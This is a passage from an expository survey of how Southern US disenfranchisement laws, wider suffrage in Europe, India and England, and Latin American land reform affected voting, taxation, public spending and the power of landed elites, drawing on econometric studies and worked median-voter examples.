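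Mississippi's old registration figures, which a 1962 federal lawsuit made the state supply, allow a rare check on estimates of Black registration. In the average county, 14.3 percent of Black men had registered in 1896, whereas Kousser had put the figure at 8.5 percent. The county average is higher because it counts every county equally, and registration was lower where more Black people lived. When Bertocchi and Dimico divide the number of registered Black men by the state's Black male population, they also get 8.5 percent.

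### How each law worked

South Carolina's "eight-box" law of 1882 required a separate ballot for each office and a separate box for each ballot. Officials threw out any ballot in the wrong box. They kept changing the order of the boxes so that a literate friend could not arrange an illiterate man's ballots in advance, according to the University of Michigan's *Techniques of Direct Disenfranchisement, 1880-1965*. In some states, one mistake cancelled all of a voter's ballots.

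The secret ballot freed rural voters from their landlords in Chile, but in the South it excluded people who could not read. Before the reform, an illiterate man could recognise his party's printed ballot by its colour or symbol. Some states left party symbols off the new official ballot and banned help with reading it. Between 40 and 60 percent of Black Southerners were illiterate, compared with 8 to 18 percent of whites. In 1893 the Arkansas secretary of state praised the new ballot for weakening "the curse of the Fifteenth Amendment". *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (Gray and Jenkins 2025) found that ballot reforms begun in 1901 significantly reduced turnout even in Maryland, where attempts to disenfranchise Black citizens failed.

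Poll taxes cost one or two dollars a year, roughly $30 to $60 in 2022 prices. Sharecroppers rarely had cash, and often had to pay six to nine months before the election and then produce the receipt. In Georgia unpaid taxes accumulated, so a man who had missed ten years at a dollar a year owed ten dollars before he could vote. No state prosecuted anyone for failing to pay, which suggests that raising money was not the aim. Tennessee charged for only one year at a time, but the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Disfranchising Laws* notes that county officers could control the vote through the opportunities they gave people to pay. Key thought the inconvenience of paying kept more people from voting than the price did.

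Literacy tests gave officials even more discretion. To vote under Mississippi's constitution of 1890, a man had to read a section of the constitution, understand it when someone read it to him, or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. The registrar could accept an illiterate white man's answer and reject a Black teacher's. Some states also had a "grandfather clause", which exempted men who could have voted in 1867, before Black men got the vote, and the descendants of those men. The literacy tests were formal rules, but they worked by making a prejudiced official's decision legally binding.

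### What the laws did to turnout

The strongest evidence for Kousser's view comes from counties on state borders. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) compares each border county with its neighbour in the next state from 1870 to 1920. Soil, cotton prices and racial hatred are unlikely to change sharply at a state line, but voting laws do, so a fall in turnout on only one side suggests that the law caused it.

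Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent, most in elections for governor. Before a law passed, turnout had not been falling faster on the side of the border that was about to adopt it, and it dropped immediately after the law passed. As a check, Naidu paired the border counties with neighbours inside their own state, treated those neighbours as if the law had not applied to them, and found no effect.

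The laws also changed school policy, reducing the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. This result is less certain than the one for turnout. The estimate shrinks and narrowly misses even a lenient threshold for statistical significance when Naidu accounts for secret ballots and property requirements. State governments may also have cut Black schooling for other reasons at about the same time.

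*Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024) covers a much longer period and finds larger effects. It uses elections for president and governor in every state, comparing each state with itself before, during and after each law and removing nationwide changes in each year. In the South, turnout was about 18 percentage points lower under a poll tax, and the Republican vote share was about 9 points lower. Turnout was 8 points lower under literacy tests and 10 points lower under lifelong voting bans for people with felony convictions. The secret ballot had no clear effect across the South as a whole.

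Gray and Jenkins call these results suggestive, because states did not adopt the laws at random. Their evidence on literacy tests is also inconsistent. When they compared states, the tests did not reduce turnout more where the Black share of the population was larger, but when they compared counties, nearly all of the effect was in those with many Black residents.

Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2012), in *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, come closer to Key's view. Using data from ten Southern states from 1876 to 1912, they estimate that before the laws, Black turnout was already falling by about 1.5 percentage points every four years relative to white turnout. A poll tax and literacy test together then took away another 4 to 5 points at once, as much as the earlier trend would have removed in eleven or twelve years. They conclude that the laws sped up an exclusion already under way.

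They also measured how lynchings affected turnout. Before a state had these laws, a lynching in the year before an election reduced Black turnout in that county by 3 to 6 points, and nearby lynchings reduced it by 2 to 4. Lynchings just across a state line had a similar effect, which suggests that the cause was fear rather than something about the state's own government. After the laws passed, lynchings made little difference to turnout, presumably because so few Black men still voted.

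The published version, *Disenfranchisement* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2025), describes two stages. White Southerners first used manipulation and extra-legal means, then poll taxes and literacy tests. Black turnout fell more in the first stage than in the second.

### Why the estimates disagree

The answer depends heavily on the starting year. Turnout in Mississippi's presidential elections fell by 55 percentage points between 1876 and 1892. Of that fall, 30 points came before the constitution of 1890, and this early decline seems to support Key. But 25 of those 30 points were lost by 1880. Kousser's book starts in 1880, and from that year turnout fell by only 4 points before the constitution and 26 after it.

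States also differed. In North Carolina, turnout was 86 percent in both 1876 and 1896. About a third of the state's people were Black, so even if every white man voted in 1896, more than half of Black men must have voted too, unless officials invented votes. Key's description fits Mississippi much better than North Carolina, which passed its poll tax and literacy test in 1900.

Ballot-box stuffing is a problem for all of these studies. Democratic officials did it on a huge scale, and a false ballot in a mostly Black county looks like a Black vote in the data. Fraud may therefore account for some of the high Black turnout recorded in the 1880s. If so, the laws took the vote from fewer people than estimated.

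The studies also measure turnout differently. Naidu reports percentage falls in overall turnout, whereas Jones and colleagues estimate Black turnout as a share of the whole Black population, including women and children. If about a fifth of that population were men of voting age, the 4 to 5 points that Jones and colleagues attribute to the laws would equal 20 to 25 points among those men. On that scale, the laws had a large effect even in the study that gives them the smaller role.

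The first stage, before the laws, looks larger partly because it lasted longer in many states. At 1.5 points every four years, the trend in that stage adds up to about 5 points between 1876 and 1890, roughly the same as the immediate effect of the laws. In a state that passed its laws in 1900, it adds up to 9 points.

The studies also treat the earlier decline differently. Naidu's method subtracts any decline that both neighbours shared, so it isolates the added effect of the laws but does not measure how far force had already reduced voting. Jones and colleagues estimate the earlier decline and attribute it mainly to informal methods. Gray and Jenkins count lynchings but do not separately account for a downward trend, so they may attribute to the laws some of the decline that intimidation caused.

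Bertocchi and Dimico compare Mississippi with Alabama, which had a similar decline in turnout but did not adopt a poll tax or literacy test until 1901. After 1890, Mississippi's presidential turnout fell by about 9 points more than expected, though this result was only marginally significant. Turnout fell further in counties with more Black men, which they interpret as a sign that the constitution "institutionalized" an exclusion that already existed. But registrars who used a new law mainly against Black applicants would have produced the same pattern.

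The effects of law and violence are also hard to separate before 1890. Jones and colleagues find that having a Democratic governor reduced Black turnout by 3.5 to 6 percentage points, because his party then appointed the election officials. These officials could move a polling place far from Black neighbourhoods or tell only white voters about a late change. Democrats often won the governorship with the help of violence, but the law gave them the power to appoint officials. States also passed registration rules and redrew districts in these years. Officials using legal powers were therefore responsible for some of the suppression that looks like the result of violence.

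None of the estimates can show whether Black voting would have disappeared without the laws. Alabama offers some support for Kousser's claim that it could have recovered, since overall turnout there rose from 57 percent in 1888 to 70 percent in 1892. After the laws, recovery took half a century, and turnout in Southern presidential elections averaged less than 26 percent between 1904 and 1948. Force probably caused more of the early decline in Mississippi, but only the laws were followed by an exclusion that lasted through every change in the economy and national politics until the middle of the twentieth century.

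### Why Democrats who could use force also wanted laws

In Kousser's account, terror drove out Republican leaders and gave Democrats control of the election boards. Fraud then gave Democrats large majorities in the legislatures, which passed the laws restricting the vote. Jones and colleagues find support for this sequence, since Black turnout fell unusually fast just before a state adopted a literacy test or a restrictive ballot law. They find no clear sign of a similar drop before poll taxes.

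Fraud took more work and money than a poll tax, which only required a clerk to check receipts. Democrats had to repeat the fraud at every election with the help of officials in each county, and they often had to pay Black political brokers or offer public services in return for votes.

The decline in Black schooling suggests that Black votes had still affected policy. If Democrats had only saved money on fraud, policy should have stayed the same, because invariance predicts that an elite already able to cancel out Black votes would just spend less once those votes were gone. Naidu also finds that farmland rose in value by about 3.5 percent per acre, even though 4 percent of the Black population left. As with land prices in Chile, this is weaker evidence, because landowners may only have been spending less on influence.

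Laws also protected Democratic leaders from white rivals. As long as Black men could vote, a dissident white politician could ally with them, as Populists did with Republicans in Louisiana. Intimidation at the polls did nothing to stop poor white farmers from joining such an alliance, but poll taxes and literacy tests kept many of them from voting too. *Post-Reconstruction Suffrage Restrictions in Tennessee* (Kousser, 1973) describes Tennessee's campaign for restriction as more openly partisan and seemingly less racist in its aims than those elsewhere. Tennessee and Florida passed their laws before Mississippi adopted its constitution, and these laws reduced Black voting almost as much.

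The federal government was another danger to Southern Democrats. Federal prosecutors continued to bring cases over election crimes into the 1890s, and between 1880 and 1901 Congress seated 26 Republican or Populist candidates who had been declared losers because of fraud. In 1890 Republicans nearly passed the Lodge bill, which would have extended federal supervision of elections. Mississippi wrote its new constitution while the bill was still before the Senate, so fear of the bill explains the timing there better than relief at its defeat. Most of the other states acted after Southern senators had blocked the bill, and so had less reason to expect federal interference with their new laws.

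The laws were much harder to challenge in court than a stuffed ballot box. Jackson Giles, a Black janitor, met the requirements of Alabama's 1901 constitution, but officials refused to register him. He sued on behalf of 75,000 others in the same position. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court reasoned that if the registration system was a fraud, as Giles said, the court could not add him to the rolls. It also held that it had no practical way to enforce such an order against a state. Congress had repealed the main laws protecting Black voters in 1894, and by 1911 about 94 percent of the federal election rules from Reconstruction were gone, according to an essay from Swarthmore College.

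The laws' greatest advantage was that they removed the voters most likely to repeal them. In Tennessee, members of the Farmers' Alliance helped pass the restrictions of 1889. Many of them later joined the Populists, saw how badly the laws had hurt poor whites, and promised repeal. They never won the power to do so, and later legislatures extended the laws to the whole state.

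## Whether wider suffrage changed taxes and public spending

While Southern Democrats were taking the vote from poor people, most European governments were extending it to middle-class men, then to workers and later to women. Many wealthy people opposed these reforms because they expected the new voters to tax them. In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard formalized this expectation, predicting that when poorer people join the electorate, taxes rise and incomes after tax become more equal.

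Whether taxes rose after suffrage widened is a way to test the commitment theory, which predicts a rise, against the offset theory, which in its full form predicts no change. Researchers have found a rise in some places but not in others, and they disagree about what it means when taxes did not rise.

### Why poorer voters should want higher taxes

In the model, the government taxes every income at the same rate and divides the proceeds equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay. But taxation also wastes some income, for instance because people work less, and this loss grows faster as the rate goes up.

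Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, write a person's income after tax as

(1 − t) × y + t × m − C(t) × m.

Here y is the person's own income, m is the average income, t is the tax rate, and C(t) is the loss as a share of average income. Suppose that C(t) is half the square of the rate, t²/2. A small increase in the rate then costs this person y for each unit of the increase, brings back m, and wastes t × m. The best rate for them is the one at which the gain equals the two costs, so m = y + t × m, or

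t = 1 − y/m.

Anyone with an average or higher income wants no tax. In an invented example, five people have incomes of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28, which average 10.

| Income | Preferred tax rate | Income after a tax of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 28 | 0 | 20.0 |

Two parties competing for a majority will both offer the tax rate that the middle voter prefers, because no other rate can beat it in a vote. If only the richest three people can vote, the middle voter's income is 10 and the tax rate is zero. If all five can vote, the middle voter's income is 6 and the rate is 0.4. The richest person's income then falls from 14 times the poorest person's to about 4.5 times, and total income falls from 50 to 46 because of the waste from taxation.

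In the same example, extending the vote from one person to three leaves the tax at zero, because the middle voter's income is still at least average. So a reform that admits only the fairly well-off need not raise taxes, even if nobody bribes or threatens the new voters.

The prediction is about who votes, but people often confuse it with the claim that more unequal countries redistribute more. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this second claim can fail. If a third of the population earns 2, a third 3 and a third 7, the middle voter wants a tax of 0.25 under the same assumptions. If the incomes are instead 0, 4 and 8, the country is more unequal, but the middle voter earns the average and wants no tax.

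### Europe before 1914

In 1870 the central governments of most European countries spent less than 5 percent of GDP. In *Democratization and the Size of Government* (2013), Aidt and Jensen follow nine Western European countries from 1820 to 1913. Over that period, voting rights ranged from no elections in some countries to votes for nearly all men in others. Aidt and Jensen compare each country with itself over time and remove the changes that all nine shared in a given year.

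Government revenue per person fell as the first men got the vote, and started to rise only when about 38 percent of men had it. This turning point is very uncertain, because the fall is statistically clear only below 5 percent and the rise only above 50 percent.

A possible reason for the initial fall in taxes is that political favours become too expensive as more people can vote. A king can use taxpayers' money to buy the support of a few nobles, but a government can't afford favours for thousands of middle-class men, so it drops them and taxes fall. Taxes rise again when workers get the vote and want public services.

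Spending shows no clear dip. In the estimates, moving from no elections to votes for all men raised central government spending per person by about a tenth of its average level, and by more over time because budgets adjust slowly. Aidt and Jensen attribute the difference between taxes and spending to who controlled each decision. Elected chambers gained a veto over new taxes, while ministers appointed by the king often still decided how to spend the money.

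Growing demand for public services could have caused both the reforms and the spending. To isolate the effect of the reforms, Aidt and Jensen use revolutions in other countries to predict extensions of the vote, giving more weight to nearby revolutions. A nearby revolution should frighten an elite into extending the vote but should not otherwise affect its budget. With this method, they still find an effect on spending, but the U-shape in revenue is no longer statistically significant.

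Under the commitment theory, frightened elites may also spend more on the poor immediately, to calm them without giving them the vote. This weakens the test, because some of the spending attributed to suffrage could be a direct result of fear.

The results also varied widely by country. A wider franchise was associated with higher revenue in Austria, Belgium and France, lower revenue in Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, and no significant change in Britain or Prussia. The secret ballot had no positive effect on revenue or spending per person, but from 1870 to 1913 it was associated with an increase in spending of about half a percentage point of GDP.

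In Prussia, the number of voters was a poor measure of how widely voting power was shared. All men over 25 could vote, but the law ranked the voters in each district by the tax they paid and divided them into three classes, each paying a third of the total. Each class chose the same number of electors, so the few rich men in the first class had as much influence as the large majority in the third. Aidt and Jensen therefore leave out the third class when they measure the Prussian franchise.

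### Countries that became democracies after 1960

For more recent decades, Acemoglu and colleagues classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010. They then compared tax changes in countries that switched with tax changes in countries that did not. Their main tax estimates draw on 92 switches, some away from democracy.

In the long run, tax revenue as a share of GDP was about 16 percent higher under democracy, an increase of roughly two and a half percentage points of GDP. Taxes had not been rising before countries democratised, and the effect peaked about fifteen years afterwards. Most estimates lie between 15 and 26 percent, though one method's result is not statistically significant.

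Mulligan and others found similar policies in democracies and dictatorships by comparing different countries. Such comparisons don't separate the effect of democracy from every other lasting difference between, say, Denmark and Saudi Arabia. Comparing each country with its own past removes those differences, but it still doesn't prove that democracy caused a change in policy, because countries don't become democratic at random. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

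Inequality did not reliably fall. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has everything. In one estimate, democracy lowered the Gini for income after taxes and transfers by 2 points over five years, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1. The data therefore don't show that inequality fell, but it may have fallen substantially. Figures on inequality are also less reliable than figures on tax.

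Inequality might also fail to fall after democratisation because better jobs open up to only some of the people who had been shut out of them. Apartheid kept Black South Africans out of skilled work. When it ended, some moved into much better jobs and others did not, so incomes among Black South Africans became more unequal. Something similar happened in Eastern Europe after communism. In line with this explanation, Acemoglu and colleagues find that inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries that had already moved out of farming.

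### India's two extensions of the vote

India was much poorer than the European countries when it widened its franchise. The Government of India Act of 1935, passed under British rule, lowered the property thresholds for voting and raised the share of the population that could vote from about 3 to 12 percent. The constitution of 1950 gave the vote to all adults, which raised the share to 48 percent. *Enfranchisement, Political Participation, and Political Competition* (Cassan, Iyer and Mirza, 2025) compares districts that gained many voters with those that gained fewer.

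For each ten-percentage-point rise in the enfranchised share of the population, the share that voted rose by only 4.1 points after the first reform and 3 points after the second. Many of the new voters stayed at home, or existing voters stopped turning out. A model in which the middle voter decides policy applies to the people who vote, so a reform can change policy less than one would expect from the increase in eligible voters.

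Elections did not become more competitive either. Neither reform significantly increased the number of candidates per seat or made incumbents more likely to lose. After 1950, incumbents won re-election somewhat more often in districts with more new voters, though this result is only weakly significant.

Yet the provinces spent more on education where more people had gained the vote. After the 1935 reform, each additional ten percentage points of enfranchisement was associated with an increase in education spending equal to 5 percent of its earlier average. The evidence is thin because it comes from four provinces and the elected Congress-led ministries resigned in 1939. After 1950, the share of villages with a primary school also grew faster in districts with more new voters. The districts that gained the most voters in 1950 had gained fewer in 1935, so this growth was not a continuation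 of the earlier trend.

These results suggest that politicians can respond to new voters even when they face no serious risk of defeat, or at least no more rivals than before. White politicians in the American South also changed their behaviour after 1965 while keeping their seats.

Health spending did not follow the same pattern. Cassan and colleagues suggest that rich and poor Indians both wanted protection from infectious disease, so new voters gave politicians no reason to change health spending. Brazil's voting machines raised health spending, but the rich there could use private doctors. On this reading, the lack of an effect in India is not a sign of elite control, because a poorer electorate changes policy only where it wants something different from the old electorate.

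### Votes for women

The median-voter model gives a reason to expect women's suffrage to raise public spending. If women had less income of their own than men, giving them the vote lowered the median income among voters. Women may also have wanted different public services than men in the same household did.

Aidt and Jensen report, summarizing earlier research, that women's suffrage contributed to the growth of government in the United States and Western Europe, though in Europe only after the First World War. Cassan and colleagues cite American and European studies that found health and education improved after women got the vote.

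In Europe, the effect of women's suffrage on taxes and public spending is hard to separate from the effect of war. Finland was the first European country to enfranchise women, in 1906, and Norway gave all women the vote in 1913, but many other countries followed during the First World War or soon after it. Wars tend to leave governments permanently larger, as Aidt and Jensen find for the century before 1914. Several American frontier states enfranchised women in peacetime, before 1900, so comparisons between states can separate the two effects more easily.

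In India the reforms extended the vote to more women and poorer men at the same time. Women's share of the electorate rose from 4 percent in 1930 to 14 percent in 1937 and 47.5 percent in 1957. The extra primary schools could therefore reflect what women wanted, what poorer families wanted, or both.

### Poor voters who prefer low taxes

If taxes do not rise after a reform, the new voters may not have wanted higher taxes, so the lack of a rise does not prove that the rich got around the reform. In the standard model, the government hands out tax revenue as cash. If it builds sewers instead, a family that cannot afford enough food may prefer to keep the money it would pay in tax.

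Chapman (2024), in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, tests whether wider suffrage changed taxes and public spending in 150 English and Welsh towns between 1867 and 1900. Elected town councils paid for water, sewers and streets, mostly out of local taxes, but could not legally provide schools or poor relief. Who could vote varied greatly from town to town. To vote, men had to be householders who had lived in the town and paid local taxes for long enough. Many poor tenants paid these taxes through their landlords, and local officials independent of the town council decided whether those tenants qualified.

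Spending rose as the franchise widened to about half of men, which mostly brought in the middle class. Beyond that point, the additional voters were poorer and spending fell by up to 25 percent of the typical town's level, while tax receipts fell by up to 15 percent.

This is the opposite of the U-shape that Aidt and Jensen found in national revenue. An earlier study of English towns by Aidt and others used similar data but also reached a different result from Chapman's. Chapman repeated its analysis and attributes the difference to his larger and more complete set of towns.

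Differences between towns might still explain the pattern, for example if fast-growing towns needed more sewers and also had more newcomers who failed the residence test. Chapman controls for population growth and crowding, and also studies reforms between 1869 and 1878, when Parliament shortened the residence requirement and protected the voting rights of tenants who paid local taxes through their landlords. Taxes and spending then grew more slowly in towns where these reforms raised the share of poor voters than in towns where they did not.

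If the poor sometimes side with the rich against public spending, an elite has a reason to give the vote to everyone at once instead of only to the middle class. Chapman suggests this may help explain why the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli supported the Reform Act of 1867.

A reform in 1894 is a sharper test because it changed both town councils and the boards that ran poor relief. Chapman (2016), in *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure*, argues that poorer citizens may want relatively little public infrastructure. After the reform, councils in the towns it made more democratic spent less on infrastructure than councils in towns that had democratised earlier.

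Poor relief showed the opposite pattern. Before 1894, richer property owners had more votes in elections to the relief boards, voting was not secret, and unelected magistrates also took part. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Chapman 2026) finds that after the reform removed these rules, relief spending rose more in areas where incomes were more unequal. Meltzer and Richard's model predicts this result.

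In the same country and decade, democratisation raised spending that went directly to the poor and lowered spending on pipes and roads. Neither an all-powerful elite nor a general dislike of taxes explains both results. In a study that measures only total spending, the two changes could offset each other, making it look as if democratisation had no effect.

### Benefits that go to the middle class

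Another possibility is that democracy gives the deciding vote to the middle class, which then taxes both the rich and the poor for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler called this Director's Law, after his colleague Aaron Director. Taxes would then rise, but inequality could rise or fall.

A made-up example shows why. Three poor people earn 5 each, six middle-class people earn 8 each, and one rich person earns 15. The middle class has a majority, so it imposes a 20 percent tax on everyone and keeps all the proceeds. Ignoring any waste, each poor person ends up with 4, each middle-class person with 9, and the rich person with 12. The Gini coefficient rises from 16.2 to 16.9. If the rich person had earned 40 instead, the same policy would have lowered it from 34.1 to 31.3, because more of the money would have come from the rich person.

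Acemoglu and colleagues find some support for this in their data. Democracy tended to raise both taxes and inequality in countries where the middle class was well off relative to the rich and the poor. They treat the evidence as preliminary because it comes from splitting a limited number of regime changes by type of country.

The rising side of Chapman's curve also fits. Middle-class voters in English towns had enough to eat and wanted clean water, so spending grew as they gained influence. They got the services they wanted, but sewers also benefited the poor, so the towns are not evidence that the middle class gained at anyone else's expense.

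Middle-class voters do not always want more spending. In 1896 the Netherlands gave the vote to men who paid certain taxes, earned enough, or paid enough rent, and set lower thresholds in municipalities it classed as cheaper to live in. Provincial officials called the classification "strikingly incorrect". *Dynamics of Democratization* (Machielsen and van Besouw, 2026) compares otherwise similar municipalities that gained more or fewer voters because of these errors.

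Municipalities that gained more voters spent less by 1903. The savings came from administration and tax collection, with no significant change in spending on poor relief or schools. The estimate for schools is very imprecise, so it is weak evidence that voters protected school spending. The study is a preliminary draft whose text and tables give different sizes for the effect, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its estimated size. The new voters were mostly middle-income taxpayers, so the result shows what they wanted from local government but doesn't show what the poor would have chosen.

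### Upper chambers with a veto

Even a majority that agrees on higher taxes may be unable to pass them. In much of nineteenth-century Europe, voters elected only the lower house, and kings and unelected upper chambers kept considerable power. Britain's House of Lords rejected a budget with new taxes on land in 1909, and lost its veto over such bills two years later.

*Political Institutions and the Distributional Consequences of Suffrage Extension* (Abou-Chadi and Orlowski, 2015) uses a difference-in-differences design to examine government spending and inheritance taxes in eleven Western European countries between 1880 and 1938. Extending the vote generally increased redistribution, but not in countries where a second chamber could block new laws.

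Under electoral rules that gave each district's seat to the candidate with the most votes, wider suffrage did less to increase spending on services that everyone can use. Politicians under such rules have more reason to direct money to particular places or groups.

This kind of veto is legal power that the reform left in place, like the power of Chile's appointed senators, so it is not a case of offset. But as with the constitutions that departing dictators wrote, some of the veto's apparent effect may come from the elite's wealth, because a strong landed class was better able to keep an upper chamber powerful.

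### How much elites offset

The average rise in taxes after 1960, the extra schools in India and the extra poor relief in England are evidence against the idea that elites, as a general rule, fully offset the effects of reform. It is harder to rule out that they offset some of those effects.

The most direct evidence comes from the English relief boards. Chapman finds that after the 1894 reform, spending on relief rose less in areas where landed elites held political power. The law had changed in the same way everywhere, so the difference suggests that these elites had influence beyond what the law gave them. The smaller rise alone does not show that they increased their efforts after 1894, because influence they already had could explain it.

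Across countries, Acemoglu and colleagues find that inequality tends to rise after democratisation where a few people own most of the land, which they interpret as partial capture by landed elites. But capture in its simplest form would leave inequality unchanged, so it can't explain a rise by itself. Landowners might fight harder once they face elections, as in the model in which a captured democracy represses labour more than a dictatorship does. Or they might fail to stop new taxes but steer how the money is spent, for example towards elite universities instead of primary schools.

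The second possibility would explain why taxes rose but inequality did not reliably fall. In the same data, however, more children went to secondary school after countries democratised, which suggests that the benefits reached well beyond a small elite. Figures on who received the new spending would be more useful for resolving this than further figures on how much governments raised.

Elites can also act before a reform. Cassan and colleagues cite Pavithra Suryanarayan's finding that revenue fell around India's first, very narrow extension of the vote in 1919. If elites weakened tax collection because they expected poorer voters to gain control of it, a comparison that starts on the day of the reform would miss their response.

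The rich may also block the democratisations that would cost them most. Studies of the reforms that went ahead would then find small average effects, even if wider suffrage would have greatly changed taxes and spending in the countries where it was blocked.

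## Whether land reform broke landed elites in Latin America

Land reform targets the estate itself, whereas a higher tax leaves the landowner with the estate, the workers who live on it and most of the income that pays for his influence. In the offset model, land reform removes both the rent that makes influence worth buying and much of the money that buys it, so it should weaken a landed elite far more than a wider franchise does. But owners can anticipate reform, and they have a strong incentive to use their power while they still have it.

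### Kinds of reform and ways around them

Governments have redistributed land in three main ways. Under expropriation, the state takes land above a legal limit, usually pays some compensation, and gives the land to tenants or labourers. Under negotiated purchase, it buys only from owners who agree to sell, or lends peasants the money to buy. Under settlement programmes, it gives out public land, often on a frontier. This takes no land from existing owners, although labourers who can get plots may demand higher wages.

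Suppose a landowner has 900 hectares and a new law sets a limit of 150. He can escape expropriation by signing over 150 hectares each to his wife, his brother and his three children before the officials arrive. The land register then lists six farms of legal size, but he still runs all of them. If the law disregards recent transfers, he may seek an exemption instead, for example by planting sugar on idle fields where plantations are exempt.

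A landowner can also go to court. Each year of delay gives him another harvest, and a friendlier government may take office in the meantime. If he loses, an assessor who owes him a favour can value the land at twice its market price. The reform budget then buys half as much land, and the owner has more cash to spend on politics than before. A cousin on the local land committee can still decide who gets the plots. Under negotiated purchase, the owner can avoid most of these manoeuvres, since he can sell his worst fields and keep the rest.

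Landowners can also defeat a reform in the capital. According to Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a reform can fail there because the president opposes it, the legislature cuts off its funding, landed elites control the bureaucracy, or judges strike it down.

### Why dictators took more land than democracies

Albertus found that dictatorships in Latin America took more land than elected governments did, and that land reform occurred more often under dictatorship than under democracy. This is the opposite of what one would expect if poor voters want redistribution. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that governments in the region expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, an area about the size of Peru.

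The totals are less certain than the pattern. In an early draft of *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Albertus counted about 140 million hectares of private land expropriated between 1951 and 1990, more than the later figure for a period twice as long. Some of the difference may be land that governments took but never redistributed.

The draft also shows that the amount of land taken varied more among dictatorships than among democracies, so dictatorship alone can't explain it. In his 2015 analysis, Albertus proposes two conditions for land reform. The rulers must depend on a different coalition from the landowners, and few institutions must be able to block them. Taking land would endanger the position of a ruler whose supporters own estates, but a ruler with other supporters can use it to remove a dangerous rival and show those supporters that he is on their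 side, even if they get none of the land.

Dictators meet the second condition more often because they seldom face an independent court or congress. Among democracies, Albertus expects more redistribution where a simple majority can govern than where many bodies hold a veto. This resembles the European evidence on upper chambers, which could block the redistribution that new voters wanted.

Fear of a coup may restrain elected governments as well. When Latin American countries became democracies, farms larger than family size held on average 78 percent of their cultivated land, compared with 56 percent in new democracies elsewhere. In his draft, Albertus suggests that landowners accepted democracy despite this inequality because generals were harder to predict than voters, and that voters kept their demands modest so that landowners would not back a coup. Guatemala's elected government expropriated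 estates from 1952, and Chile's did so on a large scale in the years before 1973. Their armies overthrew both governments, and the new rulers returned much of the land.

On this reading, landowners under democracy held de facto power that they rarely had to use. The low figures for democracies would then reflect the threat of force as well as the effect of vetoes.

Counting hectares also leaves out who received them. Davies and colleagues model a dictator who uses land to prevent democracy. They assume that a democracy would tax all income from land and share it equally, while the dictator taxes nobody. Suppose the average holding is 10 hectares. Under democracy, a tiller with 2 hectares would gain the income from 8, and a landowner with 40 would lose the income from 30. If the dictator gives either man 3 more hectares, democracy becomes less attractive to that man by the income from 3 hectares.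 Because the effect is the same for both, the dictator gives land to whichever group has more political weight and is easier to sway.

That group may be the elite, so a dictator's land reform can make landholding more unequal. Davies and colleagues find this more likely where landholding was already unequal. Their leading example is Zimbabwe, where a new Black elite took over some of the large white-owned farms.

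### How Peru removed its landed class

Peru tried land reform under an elected government and then, five years later, under a military one. Fernando Belaúnde won the presidency in 1963 after promising reform, but opposition parties controlled Congress. The 1964 reform law largely spared the sugar estates of the north coast, owned by some of the country's most powerful families, and the government took little land.

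General Juan Velasco Alvarado overthrew Belaúnde in October 1968 and closed Congress. Many of his officers came from provincial middle-class families without estates, and they saw landowners as a cause of the rural unrest that the army had to put down. The new government issued its own reform law in June 1969, and soldiers occupied the large sugar estates almost at once.

The generals blocked most of the ways landowners usually avoided expropriation. Special agrarian courts heard the owners' appeals, so ordinary judges could not delay the seizures. The state paid mainly in long-term bonds, which inflation later made almost worthless, so owners could not convert their estates into cash of equal value. By the end of the 1970s, the state had expropriated about 9 million hectares.

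Peru's land reform is the strongest Latin American case for the idea that an elite falls when it loses its resources. Large landowners stopped being a national political force. They lost their estates before most of the peasants who worked their land could vote, because Peru did not let illiterate people vote until its 1979 constitution.

The same outcome is weaker evidence that such reform gives the rural poor power. The government turned the big estates into cooperatives, which mostly benefited their permanent workers. Seasonal labourers and many highland communities got little. Members broke up most of the cooperatives in the 1980s. After the government lifted its limits on landholding in the 1990s, companies built up large export farms on the coast, but the old landlord class did not return.

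### Peasants who got land without full title

Landed elites can evade a reform and keep their land, or they can capture the reform by controlling who benefits when the state hands out land. In Mexico, the old estate owners permanently lost a great deal of land, and the state took over much of the power they had held over peasants.

President Lázaro Cárdenas used the 1917 constitution to break up large estates across Mexico in the 1930s. Most beneficiaries received land through an ejido, a community that held it under state supervision. Members could farm a plot and usually pass it to an heir, but they could not legally sell or rent it. The law also barred them from mortgaging it, so they depended on state banks for credit. Officials influenced who received water, fertiliser and a place in the ejido, and the ruling party organised members into its own peasant confederation.

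A peasant in this position could lose a lot by opposing the government, much as a Chilean estate worker could lose his home by opposing his landlord before Chile introduced the secret ballot. But the peasant's patron was now a political party, which ruled until 2000.

A more charitable explanation for withholding title is that a ban on sales could protect peasants from losing their land. A poor farmer who can sell his plot may have to do so after one bad harvest, and Mexican estates had already absorbed a great deal of village land in the nineteenth century, after liberal laws broke up communal ownership.

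Albertus (2020), in *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps*, offers evidence that governments also had political motives for giving peasants land without secure rights to it. Using Latin American data from 1920 to 2010, he finds that these gaps typically arose under dictatorships whose coalitions excluded landowners, the same regimes that had reason to expropriate. Governments that withheld rights also distorted crop prices in ways that made peasants more dependent on the government. A wish to protect smallholders does not explain these distortions.

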